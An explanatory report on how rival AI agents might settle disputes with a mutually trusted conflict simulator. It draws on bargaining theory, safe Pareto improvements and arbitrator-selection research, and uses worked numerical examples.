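# Choosing and trusting a neutral simulator between rival AI agents

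## What is a conflict simulator, and why must both rivals trust it?

A conflict simulator is a program that takes facts about two rivals and returns the likely outcome of a conflict between them. Two AI agents with opposed goals could agree beforehand to settle their dispute according to that output, called the verdict. Each would then get roughly what it could have expected from a real conflict, without the damage of fighting. The idea comes from international relations theory, and most of the formal work behind it concerns states. Writers on AI safety took it up because future AI systems may be powerful and have conflicting goals, and because software agents may be able to commit themselves to agreements and inspect one another in ways that governments cannot.

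### Why rational rivals fight at all

War puzzles theorists because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the puzzle as follows. Whatever outcome a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome at the start and keep what the war consumed. An explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what stops them from striking such a bargain, and Fearon offered three candidates:

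- **Private information.** Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that the other side does not, and they have a reason to misrepresent them, since a state that looks strong gets better terms.
- **Lack of credible commitment.** One side would gain by breaking the bargain later, and no authority stands above states to hold it to its word.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes, such as a throne, do not admit of sharing, so every available settlement may leave one side preferring to fight.

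Fearon found indivisibility the least compelling of the three, partly because states could in principle alternate or randomise among the few solutions on offer.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, developed that remark into an argument. Suppose that state A would win a war over an indivisible territory with probability 0.6, that the territory is worth 100, and that fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. A then expects 48 from war and B expects 32. If the two states draw lots with the same odds instead, A expects 60 and B expects 40. Whenever a contest wastes resources and both sides know all the relevant facts, a lottery that wastes none and gives the same chances of winning is better for both. Indivisibility therefore cannot explain war by itself, and Powell concluded that the real obstacle is commitment, because the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the territory.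 He compared the lottery to binding arbitration, which parties to a contract dispute prefer to a lawsuit if their chances are about the same as in court and the loser cannot still go to court.

There is no simulator in Powell's lottery. It needs none, because states with complete information attach the same probability to each outcome.

### The simulated-conflict example

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, introduces the simulator through a dispute between two countries over a territory worth d to each. Each country may surrender or fight. If only one fights, it takes the whole territory and loses nothing. If both fight, the first country wins with probability p and each loses c from the fighting, so their expected payoffs are pd − c and (1 − p)d − c. Clifton then supposes that the countries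 agree on p, perhaps because they have a "mutually trusted war-simulator" in which the first country wins 100p per cent of the runs. They can replace the fight with one draw from the simulator, and their expected payoffs become pd and (1 − p)d.

With d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 20, the figures are:

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Draw from the simulator | 60 | 40 |

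Each side gains exactly the cost of the fighting it avoids, whatever p is. If the rivals can divide the stake, they can skip the draw and split the territory 60 to 40.

The example makes two assumptions. One is that both countries are committed to accepting the result. The simulated fight replaces the real one among the available moves, so a country that loses the draw cannot go to war afterwards. If it could, the agreement would fail, because the second country would have nothing after losing the draw, while a real war would still offer it an expected 20. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a later essay by Clifton on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), makes the same point about any lottery over a prize: the loser has no reason to concede unless it has already bound itself to do so.

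The other assumption sits in the words "mutually trusted". The figures of 60 and 40 hold only if the simulator's p matches the chance a real war would give, and a rival can check this only against its own estimate. Suppose the first country believes its true chance is 0.9. War then looks worth 70 to it and the draw only 60, so it refuses, even if the simulator is honest and the country is merely overconfident. Had the simulator really leaned towards the second country, the first would have seen the same thing: a verdict lower than it expected. Neutrality makes the verdict fair, but what gets the rivals to accept it is low suspicion, meaning a low probability, in each rival's own judgement, that the simulator is biased or tampered with against it. (How much suspicion an agreement can bear depends on the cost-to-stake ratio c/d, which is 0.2 here.)

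Two AI rivals would have little need for a simulator if they already agreed about who would win a war, but they may not agree. A footnote in Fearon's 1995 article cites Robert Aumann's result that rational agents cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about how likely an event is. Other scholars concluded that rational states cannot agree to disagree about who would win a war. But the result requires that both sides start from the same prior beliefs and that each knows the other to be rational, and AI rivals may not meet those conditions. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives four reasons to expect disagreement between AIs and humanity: AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems are hard to interpret, the war would be of a new kind fought with new weapons, and humans and AIs may analyse the same information differently. The first three apply fairly directly to two AI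 rivals. The last is less certain to apply, since two systems with similar training might reason much alike. The novelty of such a war also makes a simulator hard to test, because its developers would have no record of past conflicts of that kind.

### Where does the agreed probability come from?

The difficulty is sharper in the more general model of Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), which asks when some bargaining procedure can guarantee that two states avoid war. In the case relevant to simulators, each state knows its own strength, t1 or t2, but not the other's. Both know what war would cost each of them, hold the same beliefs about how likely each level of strength is, and know the function p(t1, t2), which gives the first state's chance of winning for every pair of strengths. Either state may reject a settlement and fight. Under these conditions,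 a procedure that always ends in peace exists only if the joint cost of war is large enough.

Bluffing can make it impossible to guarantee a peaceful settlement. If a procedure never leads to war, a weak state can pretend to be strong at no risk. The procedure must therefore give a state the same expected terms whatever its strength, and those terms must satisfy the state at its strongest. Suppose two states dispute a stake worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. Averaged over the opponents it might face, the first state at its strongest expects to win 75 per cent of the time, and the second at its strongest expects to win 70 per cent. The first will not settle for less than 55, nor the second for less than 50. These demands total 105, which is more than the stake, so no procedure can meet both. If war would cost each state 25, the demands drop to 50 and 45, and a peaceful settlement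 becomes possible.

Fey and Ramsay found that the problem is much easier if both states know p and only the costs are private. An arbitrator can then always keep the peace by proposing to split the stake in proportion to p. A trusted simulator would be valuable because it would turn the hard case into this easier one by supplying a p that both rivals accept. But it would have to work from their true strengths. If it relied on what each rival reported about its own strength, the bluffing problem would return, because Fey and Ramsay's results cover arbitration in which the parties report to an institution that then decides.

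Clifton's later essay describes a way for AI agents to avoid it. An agent holds two pieces of private information, its military strength θ and the details of a secret technology. It discloses both only if the other side has committed not to exploit the secret. A costless lottery, which the agent wins with probability p(θ), then settles the contest. Alternatively, the agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only what a bargain requires. If both disclosure and commitment of this kind are possible, a peaceful equilibrium always exists. Clifton adds that they might not be possible, because early systems may lack the ability and because it may be hard to verify that a very complex agent has disclosed what it really knows.

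Even if both rivals disclose their strengths perfectly, they still need a function that turns those strengths into a chance of winning, and theorists assume that both sides know it. In the 2020 agenda Clifton asked how the players could agree on this function, and on their shared beliefs about strength, "without generating a regress of bargaining problems". With d = 100, every percentage point of p is worth one unit of territory to the side that gains it, so an argument over how much weight to give computing power relative to, say, control of factories is also an argument over territory. Rivals who could not agree on how to divide the territory have no obvious reason to agree on the weights. They could argue over a rule for choosing between candidate functions for the same reason, and whether anything can stop this regress is a separate problem.

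Clifton suggested deferring to a mutually trusted party, who would estimate the quantities from publicly observed data. The agenda leaves open what conditions a third party must satisfy for each player to trust its judgement, but refers to political scientists' work on mediation. It adds that each side's costs of conflict are probably private too, and that shared beliefs about them may be especially unrealistic.

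### Informal versions of the proposal

People discussing AI and war online have reached similar ideas less formally. In one exchange, a participant proposed that two AIs about to go to war could pick a procedure that predicts the result, such as a simulated war or a real one confined to 1 per cent of the universe, and commit themselves to accept the outcome. A sceptic replied with what they called a hunch, that a lack of information bad enough to make agents fight might also stop them from agreeing to exchange information first. The sceptic outlined, but did not solve, a game that could test this.

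In another discussion, both sides would declare their capabilities to a trusted third party, including secret ones such as an undisclosed software exploit, and the third party would work out each side's chances. Someone objected that the answer would give the secret away. If Alice thinks her army is far superior and hears that Bob has an even chance, she will infer that he has an exploit and look for it. The proposed fix was for both sides to sign a treaty for each possible result before the third party, now named Simon, runs anything. Alice would still learn of the exploit, but she would already be bound by the treaty for the result it produced.

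A commenter then assigned payoffs to the story. War transfers 20 from the loser to the winner and also lowers the winner's payoff by 2 and the loser's by 10, so the winner nets 18 and the loser −30. Bob has an exploit half the time. Alice can run an audit that removes it but lowers her payoff by 3. She wins every war unless Bob has an exploit and she has skipped the audit, in which case each side has an even chance of winning. Arbitration gives Alice 20 if Bob has no exploit and an average of 0 if he has one, so it gives her 10 on average. But if Bob always offers arbitration, Alice can get 18 − 3 = 15 by auditing and fighting, so always accepting arbitration is not an equilibrium. The commenter counted about 17 equilibria in the game, all of which include war at least occasionally.

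This is one commenter's example with hand-picked numbers, and the commenter thought that other payoffs would probably allow an equilibrium with arbitration. Simon, the simulator, never errs or cheats in the example, but Alice still turns it down because she can change the facts before it runs. Trust in the simulator is necessary for the agreement but, at least with these payoffs, not enough.

### The parts of a simulator

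Trusting the simulator involves several beliefs, because different parties control different parts of it. The builder writes or trains the simulator, and the operator runs the agreed version and reports its verdict. Either may be one of the rivals, both of them together, or a third party.

| Part | What it does | Who could tilt it |
|---|---|---|
| Win-probability model | Turns the two sides' strengths into a chance of winning | The builder, by choosing which strengths count and how heavily |
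| Inputs | Describe each side's forces, resources and plans | Either rival, by exaggerating or hiding its own; the operator, by altering what a rival submitted |
| Code or trained weights | Carry out the model on a computer | The builder, by planting a rule that favours one side; anyone able to change the files later |
| Random draw | Picks a single winner at the odds the model gives | The operator, by repeating the draw until the preferred side wins |
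| Reporting | Gives the verdict to the rivals | The operator, by announcing a result that the run did not produce |

If the builder trains the simulator instead of programming it by hand, the win-probability model exists only in the trained weights, which are the numbers that a machine-learning system acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. A rival cannot tell by reading these numbers how much each strength affects the estimated chance of winning.

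Bias is any systematic error that favours one side. A builder who knows one rival's forces much better than the other's may introduce it in good faith. Tampering is a deliberate, concealed change to the simulator, its inputs or its run. Both may cause the same loss, since the first country is 10 worse off whenever p falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but they leave different evidence. An error in the win-probability model shows in the stated p, which a rival can compare with its own estimate. A rigged draw leaves the stated p correct, and because the first country would lose an honest draw at 0.6 four times in ten, one loss is little evidence of rigging. Rivals who can divide the stake in proportion to p avoid this risk because they do not need a draw.

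Someone who both builds and operates the simulator has access to all five parts. Splitting the roles reduces that access, but each way of splitting them leaves a weakness. If the rivals write the simulator together and a third party runs it, each can watch what the other puts into the model, but both depend on the third party to run it and report the result honestly. If a third party builds it and each rival runs its own copy on the same inputs and the same random seed (the starting number from which a computer generates its draws), the rivals can detect a false report at once by comparing results, but not a flaw in the shared weights, which affects both copies identically. This arrangement also requires each rival to see the other's inputs, and a side that relies on a secret weapon has the most reason to refuse.

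## How much bias or suspicion can the agreement survive?

A simulator doesn't have to be perfectly fair for a rival to accept it. Refusing means fighting, which leaves the rival worse off if it would lose more from the war than from the unfairness. The payoffs in Clifton's territorial example are enough to calculate how much unfairness, or fear of it, a rival will tolerate. The derivation is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real conflict.

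Assume for now that both rivals are risk-neutral (they care only about average payoffs), that each knows what war would cost the other, and that the verdict binds them. A rival whose true chance of winning is p expects pd − c from war, where d is the stake and c is its cost of fighting. A verdict of q in its favour gives it qd, on average if the rivals hold a lottery and for certain if they split the stake. It does at least as well with the verdict as long as p − q is no more than c/d. If the stake is 100 and war costs each side 10, a rival with an even chance will accept any verdict down to 0.4, even one it knows to be biased.

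How much bias the agreement can survive therefore depends on the cost-to-stake ratio. Fearon notes that the cost terms in his model measure the damage of war relative to what a state could win, so the ratio is high if war is very destructive or the prize is small. Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the actors, which would make AI rivals more tolerant of a flawed simulator. A large gap in power would make the stronger side less tolerant, because the costs of conflict shrink as the disparity grows, as Goldstein observes with the example of humans stepping on ant-hills. A rival with a ratio of 0.01 would rather fight than accept a verdict two percentage points too low.

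The two sides can also tolerate different amounts of bias if war destroys a fixed fraction of the stake instead of costing each side the same amount. In Powell's example, a fair lottery was worth 60 to state A and 40 to state B, while war was worth only 48 and 32, so A can bear a bias of 12 points and B only 8.

### Before the run

A rival usually has to decide without knowing whether the simulator is biased. Suppose it thinks with probability s that the verdict leans against it by b, and that otherwise the simulator is honest. Suppose also that it expects an honest simulator to confirm its own estimate on average. (This is a weaker assumption than it looks. A rival that expected honest verdicts to come out higher than its estimate would have reason to raise the estimate now.) Its expected share under the agreement is p − s·b, and it agrees only if

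s·b ≤ c/d.

The table gives the highest suspicion, s, at which a rival still agrees. With c/d = 0.1 and a feared bias of 0.4, the rival refuses once s exceeds 25 per cent.

| Feared bias b | c/d = 0.02 | c/d = 0.1 | c/d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | any | any |
| 0.2 | 10% | 50% | any |
| 0.4 | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The condition does not include the simulator's actual honesty, so a trusting rival will agree to a rigged one. At c/d = 0.1, a rival that puts s at 5 per cent will agree however large it thinks the bias could be, because a 5 per cent chance of losing the entire stake is a smaller expected loss than going to war. If the simulator is rigged, that rival may lose far more than it would have lost by fighting.

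### After the verdict

If the verdict is not binding, a rival can still choose to fight after the simulator states its probability and before any draw takes place. States in Fey and Ramsay's model have the same veto, and they decide whether to use it after learning whatever the offer reveals about the opponent. A verdict also carries information, and a rival has to decide how far to believe it.

Let a be the rival's own estimate of its chance of winning before the run, q the verdict, and w the weight it gives the simulator when it revises a. Its new estimate is wq + (1 − w)a, and fighting is worth that share of d, less c. It prefers the verdict if

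(1 − w)(a − q) ≤ c/d.

Suppose a rival put its chance of winning at 0.7 and receives a verdict of 0.4, with c/d = 0.1. The gap is 0.3, so the rival accepts the verdict only if w is at least two thirds. At exactly two thirds, its estimate falls to 0.5, and war is worth 50 − 10 = 40, the same as accepting the verdict.

Whether two thirds is a lot to ask depends on why the estimates differ. Fearon gives three reasons why states disagree about who would win: emotional commitments may bias their leaders, analysts may read a complicated world differently, or each side may hold private information. If the cause is private information, a rational state should distrust its own estimate, which leaves out what the other side knows. An honest simulator that has seen both sides' secrets then deserves almost full weight. If the two sides analyse the same facts differently, a rival can think its own analysis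 is better, and the disagreement doesn't determine w. Fearon attributes such disagreement to limited rationality, but finds it entirely plausible.

AI agents could disagree in this way even if they had the same test results. Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to convert a system's percentage score on a benchmark into its chance of victory. This should make a rival less sure of its own estimate, which raises w. But the simulator's win-probability model has to make the same conversion, which gives the rival a reason to lower w.

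### How an unwelcome verdict feeds suspicion

A bad verdict can make a rival more suspicious of the simulator, and so less willing to give the verdict weight. Suppose a rival starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the simulator is rigged against it. The rival thinks a rigged simulator would return a verdict as bad as 0.4 with probability 90 per cent, and an honest one with probability 30 per cent. In 100 such cases, 18 of the 20 rigged simulators and 24 of the 80 honest ones would return the bad verdict. Rigged simulators therefore account for 18 of the 42 bad verdicts, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, raises the rival's suspicion to about 43 per cent.

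The rival is reasoning correctly here. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) bases a theory of news markets on the same inference. Consumers who are unsure of a source's quality rate it higher when its reports match what they already expected. In the paper's model, firms slant the news towards their customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. A builder that cares about its reputation would have a similar motive to tell a rival what that rival expects to hear. But if both rivals expect to win, no single verdict can please both. The model also predicts less bias when consumers receive independent evidence of the truth, but rivals who settle their dispute by simulation never find out who would have won the war.

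The growth in suspicion can be enough to wreck the agreement. Suppose the rival would defer completely to an honest simulator and thinks a rigged verdict carries no information about its own chances. Then w is the probability the rival assigns to the simulator being honest.

| | Suspicion stays at 20% | Suspicion rises to 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the verdict, w | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Revised chance of winning | 0.46 | 0.53 |
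| Value of fighting | 36 | 43 |
| Value of the verdict | 40 | 40 |

The rival in the right-hand column fights. It would accept the verdict only if its suspicion afterwards were no more than one third, which means its suspicion beforehand could be no more than one in seven (about 14 per cent).

Yet the same rival would have committed in advance even with a 20 per cent chance that the simulator was rigged. Suppose an honest simulator returns 0.4 three times in ten and about 0.83 the rest of the time, averaging the rival's own estimate of 0.7. A rigged one returns 0.4 nine times in ten and averages about 0.44. The feared bias is therefore roughly 0.26, and at a 20 per cent chance the rival's expected loss is about 5 points, half the cost of war. An agreement that binds before the run can thus survive suspicion that would destroy one from which the rivals can still withdraw.

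### What the builder can take

Whoever writes the simulator can exploit a rival's tolerance of bias. Fearon describes a state that can seize some of the disputed ground and leave its opponent to accept the loss or fight. If the state knows how much fighting would hurt its opponent, it does best to take as much as the opponent will accept without fighting. Powell gets the same result for a state that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That state concedes only what its opponent could expect from war, so it keeps everything saved by not fighting.

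A rival that builds the simulator and knows the other side's costs is in that position. As an example, suppose the stake is 100, war costs each country 10, and the first country's true chance of winning is 0.6.

| Who builds the simulator | Verdict for the first country | First country gets | Second country gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest third party | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| The first country | 0.7 | 70 | 30 |
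| The second country | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

Neither biased verdict provokes a fight, since the losing side gets exactly what it would expect from war. Controlling the simulator is worth 10 more to a country than having an honest third party control it, and 20 more than leaving control to its rival. The two countries together save only 20 by avoiding war, so a struggle over who builds the simulator could use up everything the agreement was meant to save. More destructive wars make this worse, because a higher c raises the limits on both how much bias a rival tolerates and how much a builder can take.

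In these figures, the rival knows its true chance and sticks to it. A rival that defers to the simulator can lose more. Under the condition on w, it will accept a bias of up to c/d divided by 1 − w, so at a weight of two thirds a builder could take 30 from it, three times the cost of the war. The rival cannot avoid this just by thinking harder about the verdict, because if it gives the verdict enough weight to accept an honest 0.4, it will also accept a false 0.4 from a dishonest builder.

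### Private costs

An honest and trusted simulator still works when the rivals' costs of conflict are private, because Fey and Ramsay's split in proportion to p prevents conflict whatever those costs are. Private costs are a more serious problem when the rivals suspect the simulator of bias, because neither can tell how much suspicion the other will tolerate before rejecting the agreement.

A rival that builds the simulator then has to guess how far it can tilt the verdict in its own favor. Suppose the builder has a true 0.4 chance of winning a war that would cost it 10 and cost its opponent either 5 or 30, with equal probability. The opponent knows its own chance of winning and can refuse the verdict. If the builder tilts the verdict by 5, the opponent accepts in both cases and the builder gets 45. If it tilts the verdict by 30, it gets 70 when the opponent's costs are high and a war worth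 30 when they are low. That averages 50, so the builder chooses the larger tilt and accepts a 50% chance of war. If war cost the builder 25 instead, the larger tilt would average only 42.5, and it would choose the smaller one. This fits Fearon's general finding that a state unsure of its opponent's costs will usually demand enough to create some chance of war, unless its own costs are too high.

The opponent might try to prevent this by declaring its costs of war, but it has reason to understate them. Fey and Ramsay show that when only these costs are private, a state with higher costs does no better than one with lower costs under any bargaining procedure.

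### Attitudes to risk

Fearon notes that risk aversion tends to widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. It can also widen the range of acceptable verdicts if the rivals divide the territory according to the verdict, but not if they hold a lottery for all of it. Suppose a rival values a share x of the territory at the square root of x, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. If its chance of winning a war is 0.6 and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1 on the same scale, war is worth 0.5 to it. A quarter of the territory is also worth 0.5, so under a split it will accept a verdict that understates its chance of winning by up to 35 percentage points. Under a lottery, it needs a 0.5 chance of getting the whole territory, so it will accept an understatement of only 10 points, as a risk-neutral rival would.

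Suspicion also matters much less if the rivals split the stake. If this rival fears a bias of 0.4, it refuses a draw once its suspicion exceeds 25 per cent but accepts a split until its suspicion reaches about 84 per cent.

A rival that enjoys gambling may refuse an honest split. If it values a share x at x squared, 60 per cent of the territory is worth 0.36 to it, less than the 0.5 it expects from war. Such a rival still prefers Powell's costless lottery to war, so it needs the lottery, which can be rigged. It tolerates no more bias than a risk-neutral rival does.

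### Suspicion on both sides

Even an honest simulator fails if either rival's suspicion exceeds that rival's own limit. Suppose war would cost each side 10. The first rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the verdict leans against it by 0.4, an expected loss of 16, so it refuses. The second gives the corresponding bias a 5 per cent chance, an expected loss of 2, so it accepts. A side payment of between 6 and 8 from the second to the first would satisfy both. If both expected to lose 16, no payment could make the agreement acceptable to both, because their expected losses would total 32 and peace saves only 20. Both rivals can fear bias even though a simulator with a fixed bias can lean against only one of them, because each acts on its own fear and both fears can be mistaken.

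Side payments also give a rival a reason to claim to distrust the simulator when it does not. Fearon shows that a state's announcement generally leaves its opponent's demands unchanged if the state loses nothing by making it, since the state would announce whatever got it better terms. The other side may likewise disbelieve a rival that says it distrusts the simulator, and refuse to compensate it even when its distrust is real.

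Running the simulator also does not bring the two sides' suspicions closer together. If both start at 20 per cent and reason with the same probabilities as in the earlier example, a verdict that is bad for the first rival and good for the second raises the first's suspicion to 43 per cent and lowers the second's to about 3 per cent. The second then sees little reason to reopen the matter, while the first prefers to withdraw and fight if it still can.

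## Can rivals choose a simulator without reopening the dispute?

Two rivals who agree to settle a dispute by simulation still have to choose a simulator. If they can predict each candidate's verdict, choosing the simulator amounts to choosing the verdict, which reopens the original dispute.

Suppose again that the territory is worth 100, war costs each country 10, and the first country's true chance of winning is 0.6. The first country has more computing power and the second has more factories. They can choose between a compute model, which weights computing power heavily and puts the first country's chance at 0.65, and a factory model, which puts it at 0.55. If both countries can run both models before choosing, each stands to gain 10 from using the model that favors it instead of the other.

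Looking for a rule for choosing between models does not make the dispute easier to settle if countries can foresee which model each rule would select. Each country will support the rule that selects its favourite, and it will judge rules for choosing rules in the same way, so the stake stays at 10 at every level.

Either model would still leave both countries better off than war, which is worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second. The danger is that each holds out for its own. Suppose they toss a coin between the models if both give way, and fight if neither does. The payoffs, with the first country's listed first, are:

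| | Second country holds out | Second country gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds out | 50, 30 (war) | 65, 35 (compute model) |
| First country gives way | 55, 45 (factory model) | 60, 40 (coin toss) |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. In one equilibrium, each country holds out half the time, so they go to war a quarter of the time, even though both countries prefer either simulator to war. In the other two equilibria, one country always gives way, but the payoffs don't determine which. Clifton worries that AI agents would race to commit themselves first, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Letting the agents monitor each other might prevent this, but it might also encourage it, because committing first only works if the other agent can see the commitment.

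### Riker's argument about institutions

Political scientists encountered this regress when studying voting. By 1980, theorists had shown that majority rule rarely produces a stable result, because some majority usually prefers another option to whatever has just won. One response was that institutions such as committees and agendas provide stability by limiting what people can vote on. Riker (1980) replied in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* that people also choose institutions, which he called "congealed tastes". Those who keep losing under one set of rules will try to change them, so the rules are also options that people dispute.

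Riker's argument applies only in part to simulators. As he argues, a party that wants an outcome will also want the rule that produces it. But the instability he describes comes from shifting majorities, which two rivals don't have. Each can veto what the other proposes, so they deadlock instead.

Riker also thought that institutions last longer than particular decisions because people take longer to discover that a rule works against them. Legislators may need to lose several votes first. AI agents could find out much faster by running a candidate simulator on their own estimates of both sides' forces before agreeing to use it. They would also have more reason to check, since a single verdict would settle the dispute and the loser would have no later vote in which to recover.

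### Improvements that leave nobody worse off

Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents face a similar problem with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents play a game that leave no player worse off, however the game would otherwise have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example very close to a conflict simulator. Two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, with the same odds of winning as the war.

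Many such improvements usually exist, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who introduced the concept, called this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether renegotiation "just reproduce[s] the same coordination problem it was intended to solve", and answer that it does in part.

In some games, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. For example, two AI assistants might have to find a time for a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, nobody meets and everyone gets 0. A simple renegotiating program checks whether the two sides' default choices would clash. If they would, it switches to a better outcome, but only if both programs specify the same one. If one specifies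 the first slot and the other specifies the second, they still fail to meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a remedy in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player is willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, that is 1 each instead of 0. They also report that nothing better can be guaranteed in general, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly.

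For the two countries choosing between the compute and factory models, the efficient outcomes give the first country at least 55 and the second at least 35, so the theorem would guarantee them those amounts, compared with 50 and 30 from war. (Tossing a coin between war and a 60–40 split also averages 55 and 35.) The guarantee recovers half of what each would lose by fighting. But if every division of the territory is open to them, the worst efficient outcome for each country is nothing, and the guarantee adds nothing to what they could expect from war. Narrowing the field of candidates first therefore helps, although each country will care about how the other wants to narrow it.

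The theorem also assumes that the players can read each other's code exactly, that neither will punish the other for accepting more outcomes, and that both know all the payoffs. The last is the hardest to satisfy here. Rivals who need a simulator because they disagree about who would win a war have no agreed payoffs to put into their programs.

### Softening the contest instead of settling it

Two later papers look for improvements that do not require the players to agree on a particular outcome. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2, and if both send their navies, each loses 10. If each country expects to get close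 to 5, or claims to, no single agreement can satisfy both, because their combined payoff can be at most 7.

One proposal is for the countries to play a "token" version of the contest. Each country writes its move on paper, both reveal their moves at the same time, and a binding agreement translates the result into real actions. The agreement turns a payoff of 5 into 5, 2 into 3.2 and 0 into 2, and makes a naval clash less damaging. The differences between payoffs all shrink in the same proportion, so a country that would have sent its navy has the same reason to write "navy" on the paper. Both countries do at least as well as they would have in the real contest, and they don't have to agree on who would have won it.

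*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method by letting players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or trade with outsiders. In one example, a game of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash. One player can also concede, which gives it 0 and the other player 8. It would never do this without a payment, but if the winner pays it 3, it ends up with 3 and the winner with 5. In the ordinary game the winner gets 5 and the loser 1, so the loser gains 2 and the winner loses nothing. With such payments, the players can build a token game in which each loses 2 in a crash instead of 9. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made improvements more common and larger.

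The 2026 paper gets its strongest result by using outside bettors. The players create a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game and sell it to a bettor. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in essentially every game that is not constant-sum, meaning every game where the players' total payoff can vary. Choosing between two simulators is constant-sum if the rivals are certain to adopt one of them, because the compute model gives them 65 and 35, the factory model gives them 55 and 45, and both pairs add up to 100. Both rivals can gain only because they may fail to choose and go to war. Methods like these could make that failure less harmful, but they give neither country a reason to accept the other's simulator.

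They also depend on players treating two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. This is plausible for Chicken on paper, but less certain for AI agents that learned to fight or bargain from examples, because they may react to details that the payoffs leave out.

### Agreeing before anyone knows whom a model favours

The regress depends on the rivals being able to foresee the verdicts. If they cannot, they have less to argue about. Suppose both countries know that the two simulators differ by 10 points but are not sure which simulator favours whom. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that the compute model favours the first country and a 40 per cent chance of the reverse. The first country then expects to score 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points more under the compute model than under the factory model. At even odds this expected advantage disappears, and both countries can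 choose the model they think is more accurate.

A rival always knows something about itself, so a country with large reserves of computing power can guess that it will do well in the compute model without running it. Rivals could agree on the method before either has built up its forces, or before a specific dispute arises, but they would have to bind themselves to it. Otherwise the country that learns it would lose will want a different simulator.

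Rivals have more reason to trust a simulator with many past verdicts they can inspect, but they can also use those verdicts to predict how it will rule in their own case. With a new simulator, they are uncertain about whom it favours, but they also have little reason to think it is any good.

Mistaken beliefs can sometimes prevent the regress. If each country believes, rightly or wrongly, that the compute model favours it, both will ask for that model. The verdict will disappoint one of them, so this agreement also has to be binding before the run.

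### Striking and ranking candidates

Human parties face a milder version of this problem when they choose an arbitrator. Many arbitration agencies use a procedure called veto-rank. The agency sends both parties a list with an odd number of names, say five. Each party strikes two names and ranks the other three without seeing the other's choices. The agency then appoints the person with the best combined ranking among those neither party struck, breaking ties by lottery.

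de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, analysed this procedure and tested it on people. If both parties are truthful, it works well. No other name on the list would be better for both, and each party gets its middle choice or better. But the parties may not be truthful. Suppose the first party ranks the candidates Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan and Eve, and the second agrees except that it prefers Bob to Ann. If both are truthful, Ann and Bob tie and a lottery decides. The first party can do better by striking Bob instead of Dan, which guarantees it Ann. If the second party has the same idea and strikes Ann, they end up with Cat, whom both like less than either Ann or Bob.

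"On the Selection of Arbitrators" proves that no procedure in which both parties move at the same time can always guarantee an efficient choice and give each party at least its middle option. The paper therefore proposes a two-step procedure in which one party shortlists three of the five names and the other chooses an arbitrator from the shortlist. The first party does best by listing its favourite among the other party's top three, along with the other party's two least favourite candidates. The other party then chooses the one from its top three. Among two-step procedures in which each party sees all earlier moves, this is essentially the only one that always satisfies both requirements. A coin toss can decide who makes the shortlist.

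To compare the two procedures, de Clippel and colleagues recruited 158 undergraduates at New York University, 70 for veto-rank and 88 for shortlisting. Each played 40 rounds with changing partners, choosing among five options worth between nothing and a dollar. The table shows how often players were truthful under veto-rank and how often each procedure produced a poor outcome. An outcome was poor if it was inefficient or gave a player their fourth or fifth choice.

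| Players' preferences | Truthful, veto-rank | Poor outcome, veto-rank | Poor outcome, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed on the top two options only | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed in other ways | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the third. Completely opposed preferences are the closest match to two rivals choosing a verdict, and shortlisting's advantage there seems to come mostly from players' inexperience. Among players who met these preferences in the last ten rounds, 11 per cent of outcomes were poor under veto-rank, compared with 13 per cent under shortlisting.

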